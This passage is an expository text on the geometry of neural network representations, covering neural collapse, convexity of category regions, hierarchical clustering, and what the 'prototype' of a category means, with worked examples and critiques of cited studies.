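They attribute this to the lengths of the vectors, which cross-entropy does not limit. Suppose there are three categories in a plane, the readout weights have length 1, and each activation vector points the same way as its category's weights. If the categories are evenly spaced at 120 degrees and the activation vectors have length 5, each example has a loss of about 0.0011. If the categories are instead at 0, 90 and 225 degrees and the activation vectors have length 10, no example has a loss above 0.00005.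 The loss falls by more than a factor of 20 even though the spacing is less even.

The usual penalty on large readout weights doesn't prevent this. Halving the weights and doubling the activation vectors lowers the penalty without changing any score, which is another case of the arbitrariness that Armenta described. Penalising the lengths of activation vectors, weights and constants together would solve the problem in principle, but Koromilas and colleagues consider it too brittle to tune.

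Their solution is to rescale all activation vectors and readout weights to length 1, so that only angles affect the loss. They also compare each category's weight vector with every example in the current training batch, whereas cross-entropy compares each example with only K weight vectors. On four image benchmarks, including ImageNet, networks trained with their two new loss functions scored at least 95 per cent on measures of collapse and classified more accurately than networks trained with cross-entropy. On four of five collapse measures, the new networks matched the final values of the cross-entropy networks in less than 7.5 per cent of the training steps those networks took.

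Koromilas and colleagues also examined supervised contrastive learning, which pulls examples of the same category together and pushes others apart without using a readout. They found that using the category means as the weights of a linear readout was as accurate as training one afterwards, which is the usual practice. This is good evidence that prototypes can replace a trained classifier when training aims directly at grouping the examples.

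In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Farias Sales Rocha Neto (2026) report measurements that show which parts of the collapse lag behind. They trained networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 ReLU units on four image datasets for 300 passes. They used squared error instead of cross-entropy and averaged the results of ten runs. The table gives values for the last hidden layer before training and in the terminal phase. The spread within categories is relative to the spread between them, and the departure from equal spacing is zero when all lengths are equal and all angles are equal.

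| Training images | Spread within categories | Departure from equal spacing | Instability of connection patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1.25 → 0.004 | 0.70 → 0.27 | 0.01 → 0.72 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.85 → 0.002 | 0.84 → 0.19 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 categories) | 21.3 → 0.034 | 1.01 → 0.19 | 0.03 → 0.63 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 categories) | 48.1 → 0.0013 | 1.27 → 0.19 | 0.11 → 0.28 |

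Training almost eliminated the spread within categories and made the spacing between category means much more even, though still some way from perfectly even. Most of this evenness came from training, since the category means of the untrained networks were far from equally spaced. High dimension alone therefore doesn't explain it, even though directions picked at random in 4,096 dimensions are already nearly at right angles.

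The last column concerns how units vary together, which a mean can't capture. For each category, Enbar-Salo and Farias Sales Rocha Neto calculated the correlation between every pair of units across the category's examples. They kept the strongest links needed to connect all the units, listed their strengths in order and compared the lists. To check how stable a category's list was, they randomly split its examples into two halves and compared the lists from each half. The column gives the difference between halves divided by the difference between categories.

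During collapse, the difference between a category's two halves grew to between 14 and 242 times its initial value, so not everything about the category became more uniform. The differences between categories also increased, and they were far from equal across pairs.

This doesn't contradict the collapse of the activation vectors, because a correlation ignores the size of the variation it describes. The examples of a category can have almost identical activation vectors while the tiny differences that remain follow no stable pattern. Part of the effect also came from silent units, which output zero for every example of a category. By the terminal phase, between 24 and 56 per cent of the last layer's units were silent for an average category, and many of these were active for other categories. When the researchers removed units that were silent for 20 per cent or more of the categories, the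 effects became weaker but remained. They used only one kind of network and one loss function, and they don't claim that collapse causes the changes.

The silent units may explain how a ReLU layer, whose activations are never negative, can come close to spacing the category means equally. If each category used its own set of units and left the others at zero, its prototype would be defined partly by which units stay off, and the category means would be at right angles to each other. If these K means were also equal in length, subtracting their average from each would make the cosine between any two exactly -1/(K - 1).

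### New inputs and earlier layers

Enbar-Salo and Farias Sales Rocha Neto took all their measurements on training examples. In AIhub's *Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), members of the group that discovered neural collapse said they had also observed it on test data, but "at a much slower rate". *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), however, reports that collapse does not occur on test data for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

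If test data collapsed fully, every new picture of a dog would land exactly on the dog mean, and the readout would classify it correctly, as it does the training pictures. Any error therefore means that some vectors lie elsewhere. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists an accuracy of 95.5 per cent for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and 54.8 per cent for a larger one on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories. In the second network, almost half of the new pictures must lie outside their own category's decision region, however tightly the training pictures cluster.

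It isn't clear whether a network benefits from collapsing further. Papyan and colleagues found that generalisation and robustness improved during the terminal phase. *Limitations of Neural Collapse* describes several settings in which more collapse on the training data was associated with worse test performance, both on the same task and when the network was reused for another. The second effect would be expected, because if all dog pictures had exactly the same activation vector, the layer would contain no information for telling a terrier from a poodle, although small differences may survive in practice. Yet Koromilas and colleagues, whose networks came closer to full collapse, report an average relative improvement of 5.5 per cent on new tasks. Their networks also had different loss functions, so the improvement may not be due to the collapse.

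Earlier layers are less collapsed. In the six-layer networks, the spread within categories shrank from each layer to the next, and it shrank in every layer as training continued. Enbar-Salo and Farias Sales Rocha Neto cite previous work that also found weaker collapse in intermediate layers. This is consistent with Ben-Shaul and Dekel's finding that nearest-mean sorting agrees better with the network's output in deeper layers. A prototype point therefore summarizes a category better near the output than near the input, and a tight cluster in the last layer doesn't imply a tight cluster in earlier layers.

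### Unequal categories, many categories and language models

The proofs assume that all categories are equally common. Koromilas and colleagues note that imbalance distorts the equal spacing and slows convergence. This may be because every example of a common category pushes the readout weights of all other categories away from itself. Two rare categories get most of their pushes from the same common ones, so they are pushed in similar directions, and they have few examples of their own to push each other apart. As a result, they can end up closer together than two common categories would.

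K directions with a cosine of -1/(K - 1) between every pair need at least K - 1 dimensions, so a plane can hold only three equally spaced categories. With too few dimensions, some categories have to be closer together than others. Four categories in a plane can at best form a square, in which each is 90 degrees from two others and 180 degrees from the third. Ten categories spaced evenly around a circle are only 36 degrees from their neighbours. Liu and colleagues point out that a fully collapsed network has no systematic tendency to confuse particular pairs of categories. The spacing of the means in such a network would also not show that a dog is more like a wolf than like a lorry.

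Some real networks exceed this limit. The image model that Tětková and colleagues studied has 1,000 categories, which would need 999 dimensions for perfectly equal spacing, but its last layer has only 768. Language models exceed the limit by much more. A model that predicts words can be treated as a classifier with one category for each item in its vocabulary, and RoBERTa, a language model with 768-dimensional activation vectors, has about 50,000 items. At most 2n directions in n dimensions can all be at least 90 degrees apart, which is 1,536 for RoBERTa, so some of its vocabulary items must point in directions less than 90 degrees apart.

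Word prediction also violates the other conditions. A few words are extremely common and most are rare. Many contexts allow more than one continuation, so even a perfect model could not classify all its training examples correctly. Training therefore never enters the terminal phase as Papyan and colleagues define it. We should not expect all the contexts of a word to converge on a single point.

A language model fine-tuned to sort texts into a few topics, by contrast, has far more dimensions than categories. But fine-tuning is often short. When Tětková and colleagues trained RoBERTa to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics, they stopped after three passes over the data, when its performance on held-out posts no longer improved.

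### Convex regions without collapse

Tětková and colleagues looked for a weaker kind of order that a network could have before training on category labels. They started from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's hypothesis that natural concepts occupy convex regions in human conceptual spaces. If a concept is convex, a learner can generalise by treating anything that lies between known examples as belonging to it too. Gärdenfors has argued that this makes it possible to learn a concept from only a few examples.

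They measured convexity in two ways. For the straight-line score, they took pairs of inputs that the network puts in the same category, placed ten evenly spaced points on the line between their activation vectors, and fed these points through the rest of the network. The score is the percentage of points that the network assigns to the same category as the two inputs.

The graph score uses a graph in which each recorded activation vector is linked to its ten nearest neighbours. For two members of a category, the score is the percentage of intermediate points on the shortest path between them that also belong to the category. It is 100 per cent if the two are directly linked and zero if no path exists.

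Suppose the sonar network's mine echoes formed two groups, one from the side of the cylinder and one from its end, both on the same side of a flat boundary. Every straight line between the groups would stay on the mine side, so the straight-line score would be 100 per cent however wide the gap. The shortest path through recorded points might have to pass through rock echoes, which would lower the graph score. A crescent of closely spaced points could have a high graph score and a low straight-line score, because a path can follow the curve while a straight line leaves it. In real networks, the two scores correlate only moderately across categories (0.57).

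The graph score is more sensitive than the straight-line score to the arbitrary choice of weights. Stretching one unit's activation values can change which points are nearest neighbours, and therefore the paths between points, but it doesn't affect the straight-line score. Rotating or uniformly enlarging the whole space doesn't change the graph score.

In the last layer, the convexity score is always 100 per cent for the network's own labels, because a linear readout has convex decision regions whatever its weights. A perfect score there is therefore not evidence of what the network has learned. If the analyst uses labels that people gave instead, misclassified examples can leave a category with dents or separate parts.

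Tětková and colleagues applied both measures to five networks trained on unlabelled data. They measured each network before fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples), using a linear probe to provide the categories, and again afterwards. The table shows how accurately the networks classified in each condition, along with the random-label baseline for the graph score.

| Inputs | Network | Categories | Graph score for random labels | Accuracy with probe | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
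|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | data2vec | 1,000 | about 0.1% | 46.8% | 83.6% |
| Wrist movements | ResNet for motion data | 4 | about 25% | 72.2% | 77.0% |
| Spoken digits | wav2vec 2.0 | 10 | about 10% | 64% | 99.9% |
| Newsgroup posts | RoBERTa | 20 | about 5% | 60% | 69% |
| Blood cells | I-JEPA | 8 | about 12.5% | 85.3% | 93.5% |

All five networks scored well above the random baseline, before and after fine-tuning. In the network for wrist movements, the straight-line score before fine-tuning rose from about 80 per cent in the first layer measured to 100 per cent in the last, where that score is guaranteed. In RoBERTa, that score rose steeply over the second half of the network, while the graph score stayed roughly level. For spoken digits, both scores generally rose with depth. The photographs had the lowest scores, but also the lowest random baseline.

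Part of the rise in the straight-line score probably comes from the network's architecture, because layers nearer the output have fewer layers after them that could bend their decision regions, until only the linear readout is left. The graph score is better evidence of learned order because no such guarantee applies to it. But random labels are an easy baseline to beat, and beating them doesn't show how much of the order came from training.

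Fine-tuning generally made the regions more convex. This fits with neural collapse, in which training on labels draws each category's examples together, though these networks were probably far from full collapse. However, the regions compared didn't contain the same examples before and after fine-tuning. The probe on the spoken-digit network got more than a third of the recordings wrong, so the region it assigned to "seven" before fine-tuning contained a rather different set of recordings from the one after.

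Tětková and colleagues also tested whether a category's convexity before fine-tuning predicts how well the network will later learn it. They compared each category's convexity in the original network with the percentage of its examples that the fine-tuned network recognised. The correlation was 0.24 for the straight-line score and 0.22 for the graph score, each with a margin of 0.06. The link is unlikely to be chance, but convexity accounts for only about 5 or 6 per cent of the variation between categories. The result probably reflects mainly the photographs, which supply 1,000 of the study's 1,042 categories.

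The study appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025. The Technical University of Denmark's announcement, *Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025), says that the more convex the regions are, the better the model will learn a specialist task. The correlation is too small to support such a strong claim. The claim also suggests that convexity helps learning, but some categories may be easier than others, and so both more convex at the start and better recognised at the end. An experiment that made some regions more convex and left others unchanged could separate these explanations.

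Some of the same researchers (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) found in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* that convexity correlates with how well image transformers agree with people's judgements, both before and after fine-tuning. This gives some support to Gärdenfors's idea that convexity matters for concepts that people share, though the evidence is again only a correlation.

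The graph score in the last layer is the most informative result on whether each category forms a single group. In some networks it was considerably below 100 per cent. The decision regions in that layer are convex, so their shape can't explain a low score. For the wrist movements, Tětková and colleagues suggest that the recorded points of one category may form several disconnected groups, and their t-SNE plots also suggest this. The labels make this plausible. People first sorted the recordings into 213 activities, and other researchers later merged these into four levels, mostly according to how much energy each activity uses. Quite different movements can use the same amount of energy, so a network could assign them all to one convex decision region while their activation vectors remained in separate clusters.

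## Do the regions nest into a hierarchy of categories?

Separate clusters inside one decision region may correspond to narrower categories, as Churchland's claim about nested regions suggests. For example, a region for animals might contain one region for birds and another for fish.

Nested decision regions alone would show very little. If a readout has regions for birds, fish and lorries, an analyst can join birds and fish and call the result "animals", but could just as easily join birds and lorries. The nesting is informative only if birds and fish also lie closer to each other than to lorries. Researchers usually check this by building a tree from the distances between points, but this method produces a tree for any set of points, including points with no hierarchy.

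### How clustering builds a tree

Agglomerative clustering starts with each point in its own group, then repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only one is left. Suppose a layer of two units has the activation vectors (0.9, 0.7) for a canary, (0.9, 0.4) for a salmon, (0.2, 0.1) for an oak and (0.2, 0.5) for a rose. The table lists the distance between each pair and the height at which the resulting tree joins them.

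| Pair | Distance | Height in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| canary, salmon | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| oak, rose | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| salmon, rose | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| canary, rose | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| salmon, oak | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| canary, oak | 0.92 | 0.78 |

The canary and the salmon are closest, so they merge first, at a height of 0.30. Under average linkage, the distance from this pair to another point is the mean of the two individual distances, which is 0.72 for the rose and 0.84 for the oak. The oak and the rose are closer to each other, at 0.40, so they merge next. The last step joins the two pairs at 0.78, the mean of the four distances between them. Single linkage would use the shortest of the four (0.71) and complete linkage the longest (0.92).

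A dendrogram is a drawing of these merges, with the items along the bottom and a horizontal bar at the height of each merge. The height at which two items' branches meet shows how far apart the tree places them. A horizontal cut at 0.5 crosses two branches and gives two groups, the animals and the plants, while a cut at 0.35 gives three. The left-to-right order of the items has no meaning, because branches that meet can swap sides without changing the tree, so a salmon and a rose drawn next to each other aren't necessarily similar.

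### Which trees reflect the data

Average linkage builds a tree even from points that have no groups, such as four evenly spaced points at 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line. It can merge 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, both at height 1, and then join the pairs at height 2. This tree looks even tidier than the one for the four organisms, but the point at 2 is as close to 3 as it is to 1. If the program breaks the tie by merging 2 and 3 first, the same points produce a different tree.

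The cophenetic correlation can reveal this. It compares the original distance between each pair of items with their cophenetic distance, which is the height at which the tree first joins them. The two sets of distances can match exactly only if, among any three items, the two largest original distances are equal. The correlation is 0.95 for the four organisms and 0.63 for the evenly spaced points. A high correlation doesn't show that there are several levels, since two tight clumps with no structure inside them would also give one.

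An analyst can also shuffle each unit's values among the items, independently of the other units, and rebuild the tree. This keeps each unit's range but destroys the patterns across units. If the shuffled trees fit their distances as well as the real tree fits its own, the real tree's fit is not evidence of a hierarchy. Repeating the analysis with a different linkage, or with new examples of each category, shows which branches are stable.

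None of these checks shows what the branches mean. A tree of words might put "cat" near "dog" because both are animals, or because both are short and common. To decide between such explanations, an analyst has to compare the network's distances with alternative trees, such as one based on meaning and one based on word frequency. It also helps to compare them with a random grouping that has the same group sizes, because large groups are easier to get right by chance.

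### NETtalk and Elman's network

Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg described NETtalk in 1987. The network received seven letters of English text at a time and had to produce the sound of the middle one. Each input letter had its own unit, and the output units stood for features of pronunciation, such as where in the mouth a speaker forms the sound. After training on a transcript of a child's speech, the network got about 95 per cent of the sounds right on that text and 78 per cent on more text from the same child.

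Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged the activation vectors of the 80 hidden units for each pairing of a letter with a sound, such as "c" pronounced as "k". This gave 79 prototype points, which they grouped into a tree by agglomerative clustering. The top of the tree separated vowels from consonants completely. Below that, the vowels divided mainly by letter, while the consonants grouped more by similarity of sound. Networks that started from different random weights gave much the same groups.

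But the task partly determined the top split between vowels and consonants. The features that describe vowels differ from those that describe consonants, so the network had to produce similar outputs for different vowels. The grouping of vowels by letter may partly come from the input, because two pronunciations of "a" share an active input unit. The tree therefore doesn't show that NETtalk learned the vowel category from unstructured examples.

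Jeffrey Elman's 1990 network is a better example of discovery. Elman wrote a small grammar with 29 nouns and verbs and used it to generate 10,000 sentences of two or three words. The network received one word at a time and had to predict the next. Each word activated only its own input unit, so the inputs for "cat" and "dog" were no more similar than those for "cat" and "break". The hidden layer also received a copy of its own previous activation vector, so earlier words could affect the prediction.

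Elman averaged the 150-unit activation vectors for each word across all its contexts and clustered the 29 means into a tree. The tree first split nouns from verbs. The nouns then divided into animate and inanimate, and the animate nouns into humans and animals. The verbs divided according to whether they took an object. Elman also replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", without training the network further. The mean vector for "zog" fell among the human nouns, a placement that could only have come from the word's context.

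These branches match the classes that Elman used to write the sentences. The test is unusually clean because the right answer was known in advance. An untrained network would still be a useful baseline, because some separation of nouns from verbs could appear before any learning. Its hidden layer would also carry a trace of the previous word, and in these sentences a verb normally follows a noun.

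### Why broad distinctions come first

Hierarchies also develop in order, from broad categories to narrow ones. The psychologists Timothy Rogers and James McClelland trained a network to predict the properties of plants and animals. Its hidden layer first separated plants from animals, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli explained this order with a simpler network, whose units add up their weighted inputs with no activation function.

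A slightly extended version of their example has four items and seven properties:

| | grow | move | roots | fly | swim | bark | petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The analysis uses singular value decomposition, which splits such a table into separate distinctions between the items and gives each a strength, called its singular value. For animals against plants, each animal has the weight 1/2 and each plant -1/2, and each property's total is the sum of the weights of the items that have it. The total is 1 for "move", -1 for "roots", 1/2 or -1/2 for the four properties that belong to a single item, and 0 for "grow". The strength is the square root of the sum of the squared totals, which is √3, or about 1.73. For the canary against the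 salmon, with weights of about 0.71 and -0.71, only "fly" and "swim" contribute, and the strength is 1. The strength is also 1 for the oak against the rose. The broad distinction is stronger because six of the seven properties contribute to it, while only two contribute to each narrow one.

Saxe and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer, starting from very small weights, learns a distinction of strength s in a time of about

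t = (τ/s) × ln(s/ε),

where ε is the initial size of the distinction in the network and τ sets the unit of time. Their scaling divides the strengths by the square root of the number of items, which gives about 0.87 for animals against plants and 0.5 for each narrower distinction. If ε is 0.001, the network learns the first after 7.8 units of time and the others after 12.4. With a hidden layer, each set of weights grows in proportion to the other, so a weak distinction takes much longer to get going. Without a hidden layer, the time is τ × ln(s/ε), and the same distinctions take 6.8 and 6.2 units, so they arrive almost together.

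Smaller starting weights make the stages sharper. In the extreme case, the network at one stage can tell animals from plants but hasn't begun to separate the canary from the salmon. The two then have the same activation vector, so the network must give them the same output, and it predicts "fly" for both with a strength of 1/2. The salmon's value later falls back to 0. Saxe and colleagues compare such temporary errors with false beliefs that children could not have learned from experience, such as the belief that worms have bones.

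The tree also changes during training. At the intermediate stage, the canary and the salmon merge at height 0, as do the oak and the rose, and the two pairs merge at 0.93. By the end of training, the members of each pair merge at 1.00 and the two pairs merge at 1.17. The animal and plant branches remain, but they stand out much less than at the intermediate stage.

The theory assumes that similarity between the inputs is negligible, so all the structure comes from the properties the network must predict. For an ordinary hierarchy, the theory always predicts an advantage for the broadest categories. But people name things most readily at a middle level, such as "bird" instead of "animal" or "robin". Saxe and colleagues point out that these naming tasks usually involve older children and adults, so the results need not conflict with infants learning broad categories before narrow ones.

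### A hierarchy or equal spacing?

Complete neural collapse would eliminate the hierarchy, because all the category means would be equally far apart. If K means lie at equal angles, each at distance L from their overall average, the distance between any two is L × √(2K/(K - 1)), or about 1.49L for ten categories. Average linkage then makes every merge at that same height, and the order of the merges depends only on how the program breaks ties. A real network never collapses completely, so clustering will still rank the tiny differences that remain and draw a complete tree. The order of the merges could be identical in a pronounced hierarchy and an almost flat one, so one has to compare their heights to see whether the levels matter.

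The theory of Saxe and colleagues helps explain when each outcome is likely. Suppose their network had to name the four organisms, with one output unit for each, instead of listing their properties. Each organism would then have a single 1 in its own column, all distinctions would be equally strong, and the network would learn none of them before the others. Most image classifiers have outputs of this kind. Any hierarchy in them must therefore come from similarities among the pictures, which the theory doesn't cover, and must persist through training on labels that are equally different for every pair of categories.

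Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, followed this process in networks learning the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. They used WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific, to sort the categories into 522 artefacts, 398 animals and 80 others. A prediction counted as correct if it fell in the right group, even if the category was wrong. For comparison, they made three random groups of the same sizes. ResNet-50 reached 95 per cent of its best accuracy on the WordNet groups after 6 passes over the data, and on the random groups after 64.

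At the end of training, the network classified 79 per cent of new pictures correctly by category, 97.7 per cent by meaningful group and 87.6 per cent by random group. About 89 per cent of its mistakes therefore stayed within the right meaningful group, compared with 41 per cent for the random groups. This is strong evidence that its errors follow the hierarchy, but weaker evidence about the category means, because a blurred picture of a terrier could land between the terrier and poodle means even if all 1,000 means were equally spaced.

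Malashin and colleagues measured how much the recorded points of each pair of categories overlapped, and correlated the resulting distances with the number of steps between the categories in WordNet. (They call this a cophenetic correlation, although they don't build a tree from the activation vectors.) They first transformed the vectors with UMAP, a method that adjusts distances to the local density of points, because plain Euclidean distances didn't show the expected separation of categories. In this transformed space, the correlation for the upper layers rose quickly over the first five passes, peaked at about 0.6 in the middle of training and then declined. We would expect such a decline if training on separate labels gradually evens out the distances.

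They also tested for a different kind of hierarchy, in which early layers represent broad categories and later layers represent narrow ones. Probes on the later layers did better on both broad and narrow categories, and no intermediate layer matched the last layers even on the three broad groups.

A second way to look for nesting is to search for categories narrower than the labels. If collapse were complete, all the activation vectors in a category would equal their mean, leaving no narrower categories to find. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023), Yongyi Yang, Jacob Steinhardt and Wei Hu merged the ten categories of CIFAR-10 into five pairs and trained networks on only the five coarse labels until their activation vectors appeared to have collapsed. They then clustered the small differences that remained and recovered the original ten categories with 93 per cent accuracy on test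 pictures. The coarse labels did not distinguish the two categories in a pair, so this structure must have come from the pictures.

The effect appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and its strength depended on the learning rate and the penalty on weights. An analyst can also recover subcategories that have no effect on the network's output, if the differences within a pair are tiny and the readout ignores them.

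In *BIOCLIP 2*, Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) found a much more pronounced hierarchy in a network trained on 214 million images of living things from about 952,000 taxonomic groups. The network learns to match each image with a text description, which can include the organism's full classification from kingdom to species. Related species share most of that text, so their descriptions tend to have similar vectors, and training moves their images' vectors towards nearby points. Even without this shared text, the network could not space the groups equally, because there are far more groups than dimensions.

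Related species formed larger clusters, as one would expect from these labels. The vectors of Darwin's finches also lined up roughly by beak size, and freshwater fish became more distinct from other fish in t-SNE plots as the training set grew. These patterns were less expected, because no label mentioned beaks or habitats. Related species tend to share these traits, however, so some of the order could come from the classification in the labels. When Gu and colleagues trained on scientific names alone, performance on a set of fish tasks fell by 1.3 points. This only partly tests the labels' influence, because a scientific name begins with the genus.

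The network also preserved differences within a species. With more training data, it got better both at recognising a species across life stages and at telling juveniles from adults. Gu and colleagues found that these differences lay increasingly at right angles to the differences between species. The readout compares an image's vector with a prototype for each species. A small movement at right angles to all the prototypes hardly changes these comparisons, so training puts little pressure on the network to remove such differences.

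Life stage and sex, however, cut across the tree. Juveniles occur in every species, so a tree that splits each species into juveniles and adults repeats the same distinction on every branch and does not show what the juveniles have in common. A single dendrogram cannot represent such categories, although a layer can do so easily.

### Hierarchical concepts in language models

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) looked for hierarchies of word categories in Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B. They studied the readout weights, which form one vector for each word in the vocabulary, but not the activations of the inner layers. They took 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, and rescaled the word vectors to vary equally in all directions.

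For each category, Park and colleagues looked for a vector that has the same dot product with every member and a dot product of zero with other words. If adding the animal vector to an activation vector raised the score for "dog" more than the score for "cat", the animal vector would carry information about something besides being an animal. They proved from this requirement that the animal vector must be at right angles to the difference between the mammal and animal vectors. For example, the vectors could be (2, 0) for animal, (2, 1) for mammal and (2, -1) for bird. The first coordinate is the same for all three, and the second separates mammals from birds.

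The researchers estimated each category's vector from 70 per cent of its words and tested it on the rest. On a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0, the held-out members scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out members also scored close to 0. This is good evidence that the readout contains the categories, but it doesn't test how the categories are related.

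The right angles between levels were more controversial. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, argued that they are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces", where random vectors are nearly perpendicular. That can't be the whole explanation. Park and colleagues predict a cosine of 0 between the vector for a broad category and the difference (narrow minus broad). If the broad and narrow vectors were perpendicular and equally long, that cosine would be about -0.71.

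In an online reply, Park accepted that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and described new ones. Pairing each category with a random parent didn't give right angles, but shuffling the words did, as long as every word in the narrow category also belonged to the broad one. For example, a shuffled "parent" might contain dog, sandwich, running, France, scientist and diamond, and its "child" might contain dog, sandwich and running.

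To see why with simple averages, suppose the six word vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The parent is the mean of all six, and the child is the mean of three of them. The dot product of parent and child is 3 × (1/6 × 1/3) = 1/6, and the dot product of the parent with itself is 6 × (1/6 × 1/6) = 1/6. The parent's dot product with the difference between child and parent is therefore zero. The words are unrelated, so this right angle arises only because the child's three words are also included in the parent's mean.

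Park then estimated the parent and the child from separate sets of words. The real vectors still gave right angles, but the shuffled ones no longer did. This is the most convincing of the baselines because it removes the overlap between the two sets and leaves only the similarity between words of the same kind. The result concerns the readout's geometry, and whether the model uses that geometry remains open.

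Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, proposed an explanation that needs no special mechanism for hierarchies. They observed that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text more often than their overall frequencies would suggest. From this, they proved that word vectors built from such statistics should first separate the broad branches of a tree and then finer and finer ones, much as in the analysis by Saxe and colleagues.

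To test this, they sampled trees of 15 words, up to 5,000 for each starting word, and compared the main directions of variation with those the theory predicts. Gemma's readout vectors and those of word2vec, a much simpler method based on neighbouring words, both matched the predictions far better than shuffled vectors did. Vectors that Nava and Wyart constructed from the co-occurrence curve alone also had the near-right angles that Park and colleagues had found. The readout therefore does contain a hierarchy, but this doesn't show that the model has a dedicated way of handling general and specific concepts.

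The fitted curve also predicts a weak hierarchy, with the categories in the right order but almost all words nearly equally far apart. In a small tree of organisms, the predicted dot product between two words d steps apart is 1.967 × e^(-1.235d). This gives 1.967 for a word with itself, 0.166 for bird and fish, which are two steps apart, and 0.014 for bird and tree, which are four steps apart. The corresponding distances are 1.90 between bird and fish and 1.98 between bird and tree. Clustering these words would correctly join bird with fish and flower with tree, but the two pairs would then merge at a distance only 4 per cent greater.

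The evidence for hidden layers is less direct. Nava and Wyart cite *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) for the finding that a linear transformation can predict the hidden representation of a broader concept from that of a narrower one. Such a transformation could map "robin" to "bird" and "trout" to "fish" even if robins lay nowhere near other birds. The finding is therefore weaker than Churchland's claim, which requires the region for robins to lie inside the region for birds.

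## Is the prototype point the most typical example?

A region for robins could lie inside the region for birds, either at its centre or at its edge. People have firm views on how typical robins are as birds. When Eleanor Rosch collected typicality ratings in the 1970s, people agreed on how to rank a category's members even when they disagreed about where the category ended. *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (Shea, 2003) describes other measures that follow the same ranking. People are quicker to confirm that a typical member belongs to its category, make fewer mistakes about it, and mention it more often when listing the category's members. Psychologists call these patterns typicality effects.

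Churchland's account predicts that ranking birds by their distance from the bird prototype will reproduce people's ranking of how typical they are. A researcher testing this has to choose which point to measure from, because the word "prototype" has several meanings.

### Four meanings of "prototype"

Researchers usually take the category's mean activation vector as the prototype point. Some prefer the real example nearest to that mean, because they can look at it. Others look for the point where the readout gives the category the highest score. Designers can also build a network that stores prototype vectors and classifies each input by comparing it with them.

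In the two-unit sonar network, suppose the readout computes the score 10(x - y - 0.1) and turns it into a probability of "mine" with the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(-score)). The mine mean, (0.8, 0.3), has a score of 4 and a probability of 0.982. The corner (1, 0) has a score of 9 and a probability of 0.9999, although no recorded echo lies near it.

| Point | Distance from its category's mean | Probability of its category |
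|---|---|---|
| Mine mean (0.8, 0.3), also a recorded echo | 0 | 0.982 |
| Mine echo (0.9, 0.2) | 0.14 | 0.998 |
| Mine echo (0.7, 0.4) | 0.14 | 0.881 |
| Corner (1, 0) | 0.36 | 0.9999 |
| Rock mean (0.2, 0.7) | 0 | 0.998 |
| Rock echo (0.2, 0.6) | 0.10 | 0.993 |
| Rock echo (0.3, 0.7) | 0.10 | 0.993 |
| Rock echo (0.1, 0.8) | 0.14 | 0.9997 |

The mine mean happens to coincide with a recorded echo. Two of the three rock echoes are equally close to the rock mean, which doesn't match any recorded echo. The third is farther from the mean, yet the network classifies it with higher confidence than the other two.

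Stored prototypes may also differ from the average example. Suppose a network stored one vector for mines and one for rocks, and classified each echo by the nearer vector. If it stored (0.8, 0.3) for mines and (0.4, 0.7) for rocks, its boundary would be the line x - y = 0.1. Storing (1, 0) and (0.1, 0.9) instead would produce the same boundary. Since both versions classify every echo identically, training for accuracy alone does not favor storing the average mine.

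Rosch's findings give some support to two different choices of the most typical point. Typical members tend to have average values on measurable features such as size, which favours the mean. But they also share few features with members of contrasting categories, which favours points far from the boundary. Saxe and colleagues define an item's typicality as its position along the axis that separates its category from others, so the most typical animal is the one farthest out on the animal side. They object that computing a prototype by weighted averaging requires already knowing how strongly each item belongs to the category.

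Once neural collapse has brought all of a category's training examples to its mean, distance from the mean cannot rank them by typicality. The layer where the mean best summarises a category may therefore be the least useful one for measuring typicality.

### Looking at a prototype point

People can't interpret a list of 768 activation values directly, so an analyst has to turn it into a picture, a sound or a text. The simplest way is to find the recorded inputs whose activation vectors lie closest to the prototype point. Showing several of them helps, because with a single photograph of a robin on a branch, readers can't tell whether the robin or the branch explains why it is close to the point. Giving their distances also helps, since even the nearest example may be far away.

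An analyst can instead generate an input. One way is to start from a random image and repeatedly adjust its pixels to move its activation vector towards the prototype point, keeping the network's weights fixed. Another is to train a decoder, a second network that turns activation vectors back into inputs. Cottrell and Metcalfe's face network had a built-in decoder because its task was to reproduce pictures. Decoders can fail on more varied images. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) notes that an earlier prototype network, which relied on a decoder, did not produce realistic prototype images when trained on natural photographs.

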